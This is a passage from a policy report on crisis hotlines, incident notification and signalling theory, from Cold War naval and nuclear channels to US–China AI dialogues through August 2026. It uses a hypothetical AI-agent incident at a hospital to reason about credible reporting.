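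The Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in May 1972, forbids simulated attacks, aerobatics over ships, and shining lights at the bridges of the other side's ships. A ship watching another must keep a safe distance. The Federation of American Scientists notes that each side normally gives three to five days' notice of dangerous activities and sends information about incidents through its naval attaché in the other's capital. The navies also agreed on coded signals that let a captain explain what his ship is doing, such as towing survey equipment. The U.S. Navy's *OPNAVINST 5711.96C* still included the table of signals for American crews in 2008.

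*The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* (Pedrozo, 2012) reports that incidents fell from 100 a year to 40 within two years. Relations between the US and Soviet governments were also improving at the time, so the rules may not explain the whole drop. The yearly reviews offer better evidence that the agreement itself mattered. John Lehman, the US Navy secretary, said in 1983 that when the Americans raised a pattern of Soviet harassment at a review, "those practices stopped". The Americans also changed how their fighters approached Soviet bombers.

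The reviews also continued when relations were bad. In April 1980, four months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the US Navy accused Soviet forces of six violations in eight days around the USS Harlan County, a ship watching Soviet exercises in the Barents Sea. *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler 2022) describes how the navy's chief then considered postponing the review due in Moscow that May. M. J. Cifrino, a legal adviser, objected that the Soviets could call a postponement a breach, and that the review existed to settle such complaints. The Americans went but declined the usual excursions, and their Soviet hosts kept pointing out that the Soviet Navy had not invaded Afghanistan.

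The two navies met again in Naples in June 2016, after a series of aggressive Russian passes, according to Stars and Stripes' *Navy chief* (2016). The U.S. Navy's *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow* (2021) records another review five years later. The process depends on crews reporting incidents. In a later message, the U.S. Navy complained that under-reporting was weakening the American position at the reviews.

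### The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers

In 1983 a group led by the American senators Sam Nunn and John Warner proposed centres where the superpowers could exchange information around the clock, manage crises and discuss nuclear doctrine. The agreement that followed in September 1987 was narrower. Gottemoeller and Zhukov found CIA reports showing that the Americans had suggested several roles for the centres, while the Soviet delegation wanted to keep to nuclear matters. The Americans put their centre in the State Department, and the Soviets put theirs in the defence ministry.

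The centres mainly exchange notices that other agreements require. Negotiators settle the format of each type of notice in advance, so staff can send one without asking a minister for approval. When a Russian notice arrives in Washington, a watch officer translates it and prepares a cable for the Pentagon's command centre and other offices. The two centres also test the line every two hours. Either side may send messages that no treaty requires, but rarely does.

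The best-known example is from 11 September 2001. The United States had raised its military alert, and the attack on the Pentagon had cut the usual military link to Moscow. The State Department used its centre to tell Russia about the alert, adding "This is not directed at Russia" (quoted in Hammer, 2023, *Inside the Little-Known U.S. Arms Control Center in Daily Contact With Russia*). Russia didn't respond with an alert that threatened the United States, but it had other reasons for calm. President Putin was the first foreign leader to ring President Bush and offer help.

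A failed notice in 1995 is stronger evidence for the value of the centres. Norwegian scientists told Russia's foreign ministry about a planned research rocket launch, but the message never reached the crews who watched for missiles. President Yeltsin and his commanders spent several minutes considering whether to activate the briefcases that control Russia's nuclear weapons. Gottemoeller and Zhukov think the notice would have arrived if Norway had been able to send it through the Russian centre. This is plausible because that centre was inside the defence ministry, but someone there would still have had to pass the notice on.

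Gottemoeller oversaw American arms control at the State Department, and much of the paper's information came from the director of the US centre. But the paper concedes that there is little public evidence that the centres prevented a war. There is clearer evidence that they kept running. In 2022, the year Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the Americans sent 1,182 notices under New START, the 2010 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, and received 891.

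Russia suspended its participation in New START in February 2023. The United States kept sending notices voluntarily until June, hoping Russia would resume participating. Staff still tested the line several times a day, and both sides still announced ballistic missile launches, but officials told Hammer that Russia's notices would probably fall to less than a tenth of their 2019 number.

The centres also report on weapons that governments control. This is one reason Al-Sayed (2026) argues in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* that copying the centres for AI would be pointless unless governments regulate AI companies.

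### Chernobyl and the duty to notify

When a reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986, the Soviet government did not warn its neighbours. Two days later, a worker at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden set off a radiation alarm. Swedish engineers first suspected their own reactor, then worked out from the wind that the radiation had come from the Soviet Union. Soviet officials told Swedish diplomats that they knew of no accident. That evening the Soviet news agency TASS confirmed the accident in a few sentences.

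In January 1985, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body for nuclear safety and safeguards, published voluntary guidelines on what governments should report when radiation might cross a border. The Soviet Union didn't follow them after the Chernobyl explosion on 26 April 1986. Government experts drafted a treaty on the subject in Vienna from 21 July to 15 August, and the IAEA's member states adopted it on 26 September as the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. It took effect a month later because it needed the consent of only three states.

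The 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident requires a state to notify "forthwith" any country that an accident may affect, either directly or through the IAEA. The state must give the time, place and nature of the accident, and then supply details such as the likely cause, the weather and the results of radiation monitoring. Every party must also name a contact point that is available at all hours. The duty to notify covers accidents at reactors, fuel plants and waste sites, but notice of accidents with nuclear weapons is voluntary.

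This is the clearest case of an accident turning voluntary reporting into a duty. Shock was only one reason agreement came so quickly. The experts also had the 1985 guidelines to work from, and Mikhail Gorbachev, whose government had kept silent in April, called in May for an international early warning system. Governments also gave up little by agreeing to report large releases of radiation, because foreign monitoring stations had shown that such releases couldn't be hidden for long.

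The Convention's duty to notify still applies only when radiation could be significant for safety in another state. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive metal. Researchers traced it to the southern Urals, where Russia's Mayak nuclear plant stands. Russia denied any accident there, and no state sent a notice. The levels elsewhere in Europe were too low to harm health, so even a government that accepted responsibility could have argued that the Convention did not apply.

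### Cyber notices and emergency teams

In June 2013 Presidents Obama and Putin announced that their governments would use the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers to ask about cyber incidents that looked like attacks. They also set up a telephone line between a White House official and Russia's Security Council, and arranged for their computer emergency teams to exchange technical warnings.

American news organisations reported that on 31 October 2016, a week before the presidential election, Washington used the risk reduction link, a channel meant to prevent misunderstandings, to accuse Moscow of interference and warn against more. Obama had already raised the matter with Putin in person that September. American officials saw no successful attack on the vote count, but nobody outside the Russian government can say whether the message contributed to this.

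The link has carried very few cyber notices. The US centre gave Gottemoeller and Zhukov figures showing 26 between 2017 and 2022, including those exchanged with other members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, compared with nearly 12,900 under New START. The treaty specified exactly which movements of missiles and bombers the parties had to report, while the cyber measures let each government decide what to report. Intelligence agencies on both sides also had reason not to disclose their own intrusions.

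The United States and China reached a different arrangement in September 2015, after Washington had threatened sanctions over the theft of company secrets. Each government promised not to steal intellectual property for commercial advantage and to respond promptly to requests for help with cybercrime. They also agreed to hold ministerial meetings twice a year and to set up a hotline for requests that had run into difficulty. They published separate accounts of the deal and signed no treaty. FireEye, a security company, reported in *Red Line Drawn* (2016) that Chinese intrusions against the companies it monitored had fallen sharply, but the decline had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the deal. The ministers met three times before the Trump administration replaced their meetings in 2017 with a broader dialogue, which was held once.

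Computer emergency teams exchange warnings every day, much less formally. The first opened in the United States in 1988, after a program called the Morris worm disabled thousands of computers. Most countries now have a national team, which might ask a foreign counterpart to shut down a server, or might warn it about a flaw in widely used software. The teams know one another through bodies such as the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), founded in 1990. China's and Taiwan's teams both belong to a similar body for Asia and the Pacific, although their governments do not recognise each other.

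These teams also have a sender protection that works in practice. Under the Traffic Light Protocol, the sender marks a warning with a colour that sets how far recipients may share it. Red limits it to the people who received it, and amber to those in their organisations who need it. No court enforces the colours, but a team that ignores them will probably receive fewer warnings. In the hospital case, B's emergency team could be restoring the records with A's team while the two foreign ministries were still deciding who should call whom, though B's team could not tell its government whether A had ordered the attack.

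Technical contact isn't immune to politics either. FIRST suspended its Russian and Belarusian members in March 2022, a month after the invasion of Ukraine.

### Calls between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China never adopted an Incidents at Sea Agreement. In 1998 they signed an agreement on maritime consultations. According to the text reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, it provides for yearly meetings with an agenda that both sides must accept. The agreement sets no rules for captains. Pedrozo, who worked on the American side of those negotiations, argued in 2012 against going further, because the two governments disagree about what foreign warships may do off China's coast and because most of the Chinese vessels that had harassed American ships belonged to civilian agencies or private owners, whom an agreement between navies would not cover. In March 2009,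 for example, two cargo ships directed by the Chinese government forced the surveillance ship USNS Impeccable to make an emergency stop.

The US and Chinese defence ministries agreed in February 2008 to install a telephone link, and the two ministers first spoke on it that April. Karson and Koh found that a call needs 48 hours' notice, so the link is better suited to scheduled talks than to emergencies.

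China suspended talks with the United States after Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in August 2022. On the military side, it cancelled calls between regional commanders, policy talks between the defence ministries and the yearly maritime meeting, the nearest equivalent to the naval review that Moscow and Washington had kept after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. China did not formally cancel the defence telephone link, but leaving it in place soon made little difference.

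On 4 February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. The Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence ministers, but China refused. American officials then had to decide how much weight to give the silence, which could have meant anger, confusion or a decision still waiting for approval.

Carla Freeman, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins University, gives the last explanation the most weight. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* quotes an article in which she writes that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to the United States until the top leadership has settled on a response, "which may take days if not longer". Junior officers who might pick up the phone have no authority to say anything.

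Her account fits the balloon case fairly well, because China's defence ministry explained its refusal publicly only on 9 February. But the ministry said the United States had not created a suitable atmosphere for talks, which makes the refusal look partly like a protest. The 2022 suspension is harder to explain as delay, because by then the leadership had decided to stop talking.

If Freeman is right, better equipment would not help much. Notices that leaders have approved in advance might help, because a duty officer could send one without waiting for a decision about the crisis. Gottemoeller and Zhukov want China to join such a system, but acknowledge that its government is not used to routine messages that senior officials do not supervise.

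A reply can still be useful hours or days after an incident. In April 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance aircraft, killing the Chinese pilot, and the American crew landed on Hainan island. China held them for eleven days until the US ambassador negotiated their release, though contact at that pace could not have prevented the collision. In 1995, by contrast, Yeltsin had only minutes to decide whether a rocket was an attack, and an explanation the next morning might have been too late.

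Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to restore military contact when they met in California in November 2023. The two countries' most senior officers spoke that December, the maritime meeting resumed in April 2024, and regional commanders held a call in September. Later that month China notified the United States before firing an intercontinental missile into the Pacific, and the Pentagon welcomed the notice. The launch, unlike the balloon incident, was planned, so China's leaders had time to approve the message beforehand.

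## Why a message that binds nobody can still inform

No treaty with the United States required China to announce its 2024 missile test. A sceptic could ask what the Americans learned from the notice, since a government that is free to stay silent is usually also free to lie. Psychologists, economists and political scientists have studied this problem since the early 1960s, and most of their answers depend on what the sender would lose by lying.

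### Osgood's small steps

In 1962 the psychologist Charles Osgood published *An Alternative to War or Surrender*, a plan for reversing the arms race that he called Graduated Reciprocation in Tension Reduction, or GRIT. He thought each superpower answered the other's threats with its own, and he wanted one of them to break the cycle without waiting for an agreement.

Under Osgood's GRIT plan, a government announces a small conciliatory step and then takes it, whether or not the rival has promised anything. If the rival reciprocates, the next step is larger, according to Common Dreams' *Escalation or Reconciliation* (2022). The Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives Reduce Tensions 50 Years Ago and Today* adds that each step had to be small and reversible enough not to endanger American security. Some of Osgood's ideas concerned information more than weapons. The Harvard Crimson's *Osgood Urges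 Tocsin to Continue Pursuit* (1961), which reports a talk he gave to students, mentions making the American early warning system work in both directions to show that Washington did not intend to strike first.

President Kennedy knew the book, according to the Belfer Center. In June 1963 he announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states refrained, and by August Washington, Moscow and London had signed a treaty banning such tests. Supporters of GRIT often cite the episode. But the missile crisis had frightened both superpowers eight months earlier, and diplomats had been discussing a test ban since 1958, so it is hard to say how much the announcement contributed to the treaty.

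*Unilateral Initiatives*, a Cold War-era critique, noted that supporters of such steps believed long-standing antagonism made negotiated disarmament impossible, though they implied this more often than they stated it. The rapid agreement on the test ban suggests that this belief was too pessimistic, at least for 1963.

### GRIT in the laboratory

Psychologists tested Osgood's plan with the prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game. Each player scores more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both score more if both cooperate than if both defect.

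Lindskold and Collins (1978), in *Inducing Cooperation by Groups and Individuals*, had 32 groups and 32 individuals play 30 rounds against one of four programmes, which they took to be another person. The GRIT programme stated its general intention, announced its choices and retaliated to some extent when a subject exploited it. Another programme used announcements to deceive. A third played tit for tat, copying the subject's last move, but sent no messages, and the fourth cooperated half the time. Groups and individuals both cooperated most with GRIT. In the last ten rounds, all four programmes cooperated every time without announcing it, and GRIT's lead disappeared near the end.

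This suggests that GRIT sped up cooperation that consistent behaviour would have produced anyway. But the tit-for-tat programme made no announcements, so the comparison can't separate the effect of GRIT's announcements from the effect of its other moves.

Lindskold and Finch (1981), in *Styles of Announcing Conciliation*, came closer to isolating the effect of the words. Their 48 subjects faced an opponent who cooperated half the time in the first ten rounds and every time in the last ten. After round ten, some subjects read a note that meant, in effect, "If you cooperate, I will." Others read that the opponent would cooperate because that would earn both players the most points, and the rest received no note. Both notes increased cooperation, but the second, unconditional note increased it more, especially in the last ten rounds, when the opponent was easiest to exploit.

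Tit for tat did better in a game closer to an arms race. Pilisuk (1984), in *Experimenting with the Arms Race*, let players ask to inspect each other's weapons, refuse an inspection, or launch a surprise attack. When both players were real, they used inspections to deceive, and some attacked out of fear even when an attack had almost no chance of succeeding. When Pilisuk replaced one player with a stooge who used either a matching or a conciliatory strategy, the other player moved markedly towards disarmament in both cases. An earlier study by Pilisuk and colleagues, which Zahedzadeh (2013) cites, found that a chance to communicate doesn't necessarily increase cooperation, because players can use it to deceive.

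In all these games, the subjects could soon compare an announcement with the move that followed. B's officials in the hospital case have no such check. If A tells them the intrusion was an accident, nothing A does in the next hour will confirm it.

### What words can do by themselves

Economists call a message cheap talk when sending it has no direct effect on what either side gains or loses. Thomas Schelling, who had proposed the Washington–Moscow link, noted in 1960 that such talk works differently between partners than between opponents. In *Lecture 4*, Wolitzky (2024) traces the main model of cheap talk to an effort to understand relationships that fall between these two.

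In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) illustrate two extremes, a message that can be believed and one that carries no information, with a job applicant, Sally, who knows her own ability but whose employer does not. If able people enjoy the demanding job and less able people hate it, Sally will tell the truth and the employer can believe her, because lying would get her a job she likes less. If the demanding job pays better and everyone wants it, she will claim high ability whether or not she has it, so the employer learns nothing from her claim.

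*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows that when the interests of a sender and receiver partly overlap, the sender can credibly report a range that contains the true figure, but not the exact figure. The closer their interests, the more the receiver can learn.

Suppose an incident's severity is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1, and B decides how many people to send based on how severe it thinks the incident is. A wants B to believe a figure 0.1 below the truth, to avoid embarrassment, but not much lower, because B must still contain the agent. Each side's loss grows with the square of the gap between B's belief and the figure that side prefers. B can't trust an exact number from A, because A would always understate it, but B can trust A's choice between two words if "minor" means anything below 0.7 and "serious" means anything above.

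B expects a severity of 0.35, the middle of that range, when it hears "minor", and 0.85 when it hears "serious". If the true figure is 0.8, A would like B to believe 0.7. "Serious" puts B's belief 0.15 above that and "minor" puts it 0.35 below, so A truthfully says "serious". If A wanted B to believe a figure at least 0.25 below the true one, no set of words would inform B. Governments that set up an incident channel may therefore get more honest reports from a few broad grades of severity than from a fine scale.

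Common interests don't guarantee that anyone listens. Cheap-talk models always allow a "babbling equilibrium", in which the receiver ignores every message, so the sender has no reason to choose words carefully. Farrell and Rabin think this is absurd between people who share a language. In their view, listeners start from the ordinary meaning of a message and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. Rival governments may start with less goodwill than these listeners do.

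A sender with a fixed aim can sometimes inform by ranking options. Wolitzky describes a seller with two goods who wants to sell one and doesn't care which. The buyer has no reason to believe a claim that both are excellent, but can believe a claim about which is better, because the seller gains nothing by reversing the order. Even if A wanted every part of the hospital incident to look minor, B could still trust its advice on which server to check first. Wolitzky doubts that this honesty is robust, since a slight preference between the two goods could change what the seller says.

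*Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) showed that a second audience can make a speaker more or less honest with the first. A developer that reports to B in public, for instance, is also speaking to its investors and to people who might sue it.

### Reports exchanged again and again

The political scientist Robert Axelrod explained in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984) how rivals could cooperate without trust or a court. He had invited specialists to submit programmes to play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, and a programme called tit for tat won both tournaments. It never defected first, answered a defection with its own on the next move, and resumed cooperating as soon as the other side did. Axelrod concluded that reciprocity can last when players are likely enough to meet again and care enough about later meetings.

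Incident reports fit this account fairly well. Suppose A and B each send the other a report every quarter. For each report, the sender loses c in staff time and embarrassment, and the receiver gains b, such as a warning about a flaw in its own systems. If either withholds a report, the other never sends one again. The weight on the next round, w, is how much a player values next quarter's results compared with this quarter's.

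A government that keeps reporting gains b − c every round, which adds up to (b − c)/(1 − w) over time. A government that withholds its report gains b once, because the other side has already sent its own report. It gains nothing after that. Reporting is at least as good as withholding when (b − c)/(1 − w) ≥ b, which simplifies to w ≥ c/b.

With illustrative values of c = 2 and b = 5, the weight w must be at least 0.4 for the exchange to last. At w = 0.5, continued reporting is worth 6 and withholding is worth 5, so the exchange lasts. At w = 0.3, reporting is worth only about 4.3, less than withholding, so each side is tempted to stop. Tit for tat needs the same minimum weight in this game.

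The weight a government puts on the next round includes the chance that there will be one. If a government discounts next quarter only slightly, by a factor of 0.9, but gives the channel a 40% chance of surviving the next political dispute, its effective weight is 0.36, and it should stop reporting even though it is patient.

Now suppose the receiver uses reports to punish the sender's companies or to justify export bans, and the cost of a report rises to 6. Each round of honest exchange leaves both sides 1 worse off, so it isn't worthwhile however patient they are. Sender protection addresses this problem by lowering c. Higher benefits would also help, but the sender has more control over what it reports than over what the receiver does with it.

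### Messages that cost something

Patience helps little in a first emergency between governments that have never exchanged a report. The sender can then make its message more credible by accepting a loss or the risk of one. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two ways to do this. A leader can sink costs by spending money in advance, for instance on mobilising troops, or tie hands, usually by making a public commitment that domestic audiences will punish the leader for breaking.

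Fearon was writing about threats and commitments in foreign policy, but both methods can apply to a contact channel. A government that pays engineers to answer calls at night sinks costs. A president who promises on television to hand over an agent's logs within a day ties his own hands, although the promise creates no legal obligation. Martin (2010) recounts in *International Institutions* how political scientists have applied the same distinction to international institutions.

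Spending money or effort on a signal proves little by itself. Sobel (2007) explains in *Signaling Games* that employers can learn from a worker's education only if able workers find it easier to acquire. A night desk costs a hostile government about as much as a friendly one, so staffing one reveals little about a government's intentions. Letting B's investigators examine the servers is more informative because it is much worse for a government that ordered the attack than for one whose developer was careless.

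The political scientist Andrew Kydd applied this reasoning to mistrustful states in work that resembles a mathematical version of GRIT. He argued that two well-meaning states can always reassure each other by cooperating first on something small. The first step must be valuable enough that a hostile state would rather cheat at once, but not so valuable that a well-meaning state is afraid to take it.

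Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, tested this on 321 people, almost all undergraduates. A computer paired them at random and assigned each a type. "Benign" players earned most when both cooperated, while "hostile" players earned most by exploiting a partner who cooperated. Players knew their own type and the chance that their partner was benign, which ranged from one in three to two in three. They played one round, guessed their partner's type for a small payment, and then played a second round. The first round's stakes ranged from a fifth of the second round's to twice the second round's.

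As Kydd predicted, cooperation was stronger evidence that a player was benign when the stakes were higher. At the lowest stakes, benign players made fewer than 60% of the cooperative moves, so a cooperative move was only weak evidence. At the highest stakes, they made nearly 85%, but many benign players did not dare to cooperate. Pairs of benign players cooperated most in the second round when the first-round stakes had been intermediate.

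Kydd overestimated the size of the effect. When players thought their partner was probably hostile, benign pairs ended up in conflict 60 to 80% of the time, even at intermediate stakes. This happened under favourable conditions. Under his model, benign players should have cooperated at the start in 17 of the 18 combinations of stakes and trust. Students playing for a dollar a round are a poor stand-in for foreign ministries, but ministries would also have to worry about voters, generals and allies.

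Years of accurate reports on trivial faults over an AI channel would prove little about either government, because a hostile government could send them without giving up much and save its lie for something important.

### Was it an attack?

Evidence that the receiver can check helps the hospital more than an expensive gesture does. Economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom modeled such evidence in 1981, before Fearon's paper, by studying senders who could withhold information but not lie. In these models, the sender with the best record benefits from proving it. The receiver then thinks worse of those who stay silent, so the sender with the next-best record proves it too, and this continues until only the sender with the worst record has nothing to gain by disclosing it.

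Sobel's example of a pianist shows a limit to this. The pianist can prove by playing a piece that she is at least that good, but she can't prove that she is no better. Similarly, A's developer can produce the log of an exercise that went wrong, but can hardly prove that nobody gave the agent a secret order.

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* sorts most models of communication into those where senders can't lie and those where they can lie without penalty. Server logs fall between the two, because an attacker can forge them but doing so takes effort.

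The arithmetic below uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief on new evidence. The figures are illustrative. Before any message arrives, B assigns a probability of 0.3 to a deliberate attack and 0.7 to an accident.

Suppose first that A can only say "accident". An attacker wants B to believe this as much as a careless developer does, so both say it 95% of the time. B therefore still puts the probability of an attack at 0.3, whether A says "accident" or stays silent.

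Now suppose the message must carry evidence that B's technicians can check, such as the developer's logs. Accidental senders supply it 95% of the time. Deliberate ones manage to only 10% of the time, because they would have to forge a convincing record. If the evidence arrives, B's belief in an attack becomes

(0.3 × 0.10) / (0.3 × 0.10 + 0.7 × 0.95) = 0.03 / 0.695 ≈ 0.04.

If nothing arrives, it becomes

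(0.3 × 0.90) / (0.3 × 0.90 + 0.7 × 0.05) = 0.27 / 0.305 ≈ 0.89.

Finally, suppose the channel is slow, and only 40% of accidental senders get the evidence to B in time. After silence, B's estimate is then 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.42), or about 0.39, which is not far from its initial estimate.

| What A can send | Belief in an attack if it arrives | Belief in an attack if nothing arrives |
|---|---|---|
| The word "accident" | 0.30 | 0.30 |
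| Checkable evidence, fast channel | 0.04 | 0.89 |
| Checkable evidence, slow channel | 0.10 | 0.39 |
| Checkable evidence that half of attackers can forge, fast channel | 0.18 | 0.81 |

Silence is therefore alarming on a fast, reliable channel and almost uninformative on a slow one. American officials faced uninformative silence in 2023, when China would not take their call about the balloon. Alarming silence could be more dangerous. If B retaliates whenever it thinks an attack is more likely than not, silence leads to retaliation on the fast channel but not on the slow one. Even if B trusts A much more to begin with, and puts the probability of an attack at only 0.1, silence on the fast channel raises it to 0.67, so B still retaliates. A government that builds such a channel needs to be sure that somebody will always answer.

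Laboratory evidence also favours records over assurances. The economist Nick Feltovich used a trust game, in which an investor hands money to an allocator who may keep all of it. Some investors received a message from the allocator, some saw the allocator's previous decision, and some had both. Seeing the previous decision substantially increased cooperation, but receiving a message had little effect.

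### When the assumptions fail

The hospital example assumes that A knows what happened. If A doesn't know, an honest denial may later look like a lie. A could instead reply that it is checking and will send its logs by noon. An attacker could say the same, so B's belief in an attack shouldn't change yet. But B now knows that the line works, and if the logs don't arrive by noon, B can rule out an unattended phone as the reason.

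Permanent retaliation works badly when accidents of this kind can happen. Suppose, again for illustration, that each report has a 5% chance of arriving too late, and the other side treats every late report as cheating. With two reports a round, the exchange has only about a 13% chance of lasting twenty rounds, even if neither government ever cheats. Tit for tat also works poorly, because each side can keep punishing the other for a single mistake.

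A limited suspension is more forgiving than permanent retaliation and can work almost as well. With c = 2 and b = 5, if both sides stop reporting for one round after a missed report and then resume, they must give the next round a weight of at least 0.67 to sustain exchange. If they stop for two rounds, the minimum is 0.46, compared with 0.4 for permanent retaliation. These figures assume that officials play well, which people often don't. In *Facing the Grim Truth*, a study of people playing a repeated dilemma against robots, some subjects made the strategic error of cooperating again after defecting.

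Deception does the most damage where evidence is easy to fake. If attackers could supply convincing logs as often as careless developers do, every entry in the table's second column would return to 0.3, and B would be back to cheap talk. A second source would help, since Wolitzky shows that a receiver can get the truth from two informed senders if it can respond to any disagreement between them in a way that both dislike. A cloud company that rented servers to the developer could be the second source, if the two companies don't coordinate their stories.

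Both examples also treat each country as one player, although the developer may never tell its own government. If only six in ten careless developers tell their government, the share of accidental cases in which evidence reaches B falls from 95% to 57%, and B's belief in an attack after silence on the fast channel falls from 0.89 to 0.47. B is right to infer less from the silence, but it has also lost most of the benefit it expected when it helped to build the channel.

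In the repeated exchange, B may cut off A's government for withholding a report that A's government never had. Including developers in the exchange would prevent that mistake, but it would also add participants who can each let the others down. Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2025), in *Cooperation in Multiplayer Dilemmas*, found that people cooperated less in larger groups, even though the experimenters kept the minimum patience required for cooperation the same for every group size.

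## US–China talks on AI from 2019 to August 2026

American and Chinese experts discussed military AI for more than four years before their governments held an official meeting on AI. By August 2026, official contact amounted to only one meeting, one shared sentence about nuclear weapons and an agreement to start a new dialogue.

### The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue

In July 2019, Tsinghua CISS held a session on AI at its annual peace forum, and Brookings used the occasion to ask a former Chinese vice foreign minister whether the two institutes could hold talks on AI and national security. Xiao Qian, the deputy director of Tsinghua CISS, recounts this in Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025), a transcript of a discussion among participants. The first round took place in Beijing that October. Tsinghua CISS's *CISS Co-Hosts US-China Artificial Intelligence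 Dialogue on Security Round V* lists a second round in Munich in February 2020 and two more online. The fourteenth round, held in Munich in February 2026, drew over 40 people, according to Tsinghua CISS's *CISS Hosts the XIV Round of "U.S.-China Dialogue on AI"* (2026).

Colin Kahl, who ran policy at the Pentagon under President Biden, has led the American team. Tsinghua CISS's *The China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2024) lists a Chinese team made up mostly of academics. The team also includes two retired senior colonels and a director at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank that foreign analysts generally link to the Ministry of State Security. The list ends with "a few important team members who prefer not to be identified". Developers have also taken part. Tsinghua CISS's *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue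 Round XII on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2025) records that Michael Sellitto, who handled geopolitics and security policy at Anthropic, chaired a session on grading AI risks in February 2025.

Chris Meserole, who helped start the talks at Brookings, said the founders feared an arms race in which each government built up military AI because the other was doing so. The teams published nothing for the first few years, to reduce the pressure on them. Before the early rounds, each team circulated memos, and Meserole thinks the most useful ones explained how AI systems fail. If one side believes the other doesn't know about these failures, he argued, it has a reason to cut corners on safety too. A good memo weakens that reason, and it is hard to fake because writing one requires understanding the subject. However, it shows only what the scholars know, and their country's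 generals may not know the same things.

The teams also ran exercises about accidents. Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution, a research institute at Stanford University, wrote scenarios in which players could not tell whether a faulty system was American or Chinese. At in-person meetings, Americans and Chinese played on the same teams and worked through how a mistake by an AI-enabled weapon might escalate. The two sides took turns proposing scenarios, and Schneider learned from their choices what each side feared most.

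The most visible product of the work between Tsinghua CISS and Brookings is a glossary. In April 2024, Tsinghua CISS reported that it had proposed 64 terms and Brookings 42, and that the teams had jointly interpreted 25 of them. The teams placed definitions published by each government's agencies side by side and did not force a compromise. Dong Ting, a Chinese member of the terminology group, said this work continued when substantive US–China dialogue had become difficult, but Xiao said that new sanctions made it harder to meet.

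It is hard to tell how much of this reaches officials. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* explains that the teams worked discreetly partly to build the two governments' confidence in dealing with each other directly. R. David Edelman, a participant who used to work in government, argued in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that officials rarely have time for long studies and can disown whatever the experts conclude. Members also publish under their own names. In 2026, Melanie Sisson and Tianjiao Jiang published proposals that included a military hotline for AI incidents.

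### Scientists and companies

The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together computer scientists, including the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio of Canada and Andrew Yao of China. After their first meeting, in England in October 2023, the scientists called on leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety, according to *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024). In Beijing in March 2024, they warned of catastrophic or even existential risks and proposed red lines, including that no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval. In Venice that September, they urged each country to set up an authority that could detect and respond to AI incidents.

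Scientists who sign such statements are usually already worried, so their agreement is weak evidence of what either government would accept. It does show that the two countries' leading researchers don't share their governments' disagreement.

Companies approached the problem from the other end, by asking which Cold War practices would work for AI models. Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2023), in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, reported on a workshop that OpenAI held with the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab at the University of California. The participants discussed how large AI models might cause or worsen conflict between states, and proposed six measures:

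- crisis hotlines
- sharing reports of incidents
- published documents that describe what a model can do and how its developer tested it
- watermarks and other records of where a piece of content came from
- joint exercises, including attempts to make a model misbehave
- sharing datasets and tests

A developer can publish a description of its model on its own, without the agreement between governments that a hotline requires. Companies could therefore begin the measures while diplomats were still deciding whether to meet. The proceedings list authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Hugging Face, among them Sellitto, but none from a Chinese institution. The workshop could not establish whether an American company's test results would reassure Chinese officials.

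### From Bletchley to Geneva

The US and Chinese governments first signed a shared statement on the dangers of the most advanced AI models in November 2023, at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England. They joined 26 other countries and the European Union in a nonbinding declaration that such models could do serious harm through deliberate misuse or loss of control. Two weeks later, Biden and Xi met in California and endorsed a dialogue on AI between their two governments.

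US and Chinese officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The agenda is still unclear. *More Voices Would Help AI Dialogue* (Xu and Sun, 2024) describes an agreement to discuss areas of concern and explain each country's approach to AI risks, with an emphasis on the safety of advanced systems. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) describes a meeting about military uses.

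The United States sent technical experts led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while China sent political and foreign policy officials. MacCarthy and Schonander blame this mismatch for the discussion drifting into politics and trade. Afterwards the White House said its officials had raised misuse of AI, including by China, and China's foreign ministry said its side had objected to American restrictions on Chinese AI. Ryan Hass, who directs Brookings' China centre, later called the meeting "shambolic" because neither side had prepared enough to agree on an agenda.

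China formally assigns AI to its foreign ministry's arms control department. The United States has no equivalent and spreads the subject across the White House, the State Department, the Pentagon and other agencies, The Straits Times reported. An invitation to talk about AI can therefore bring together officials with mismatched roles unless someone settles the list of participants beforehand.

No second round followed. According to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), the Trump administration, which took office in January 2025, never put one on the agenda. But Biden's officials also held none in the eight months they had left after Geneva. Hass's account of a badly prepared meeting explains those months better than the change of president does, though the approaching election probably also made both governments reluctant to put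 effort into the talks.

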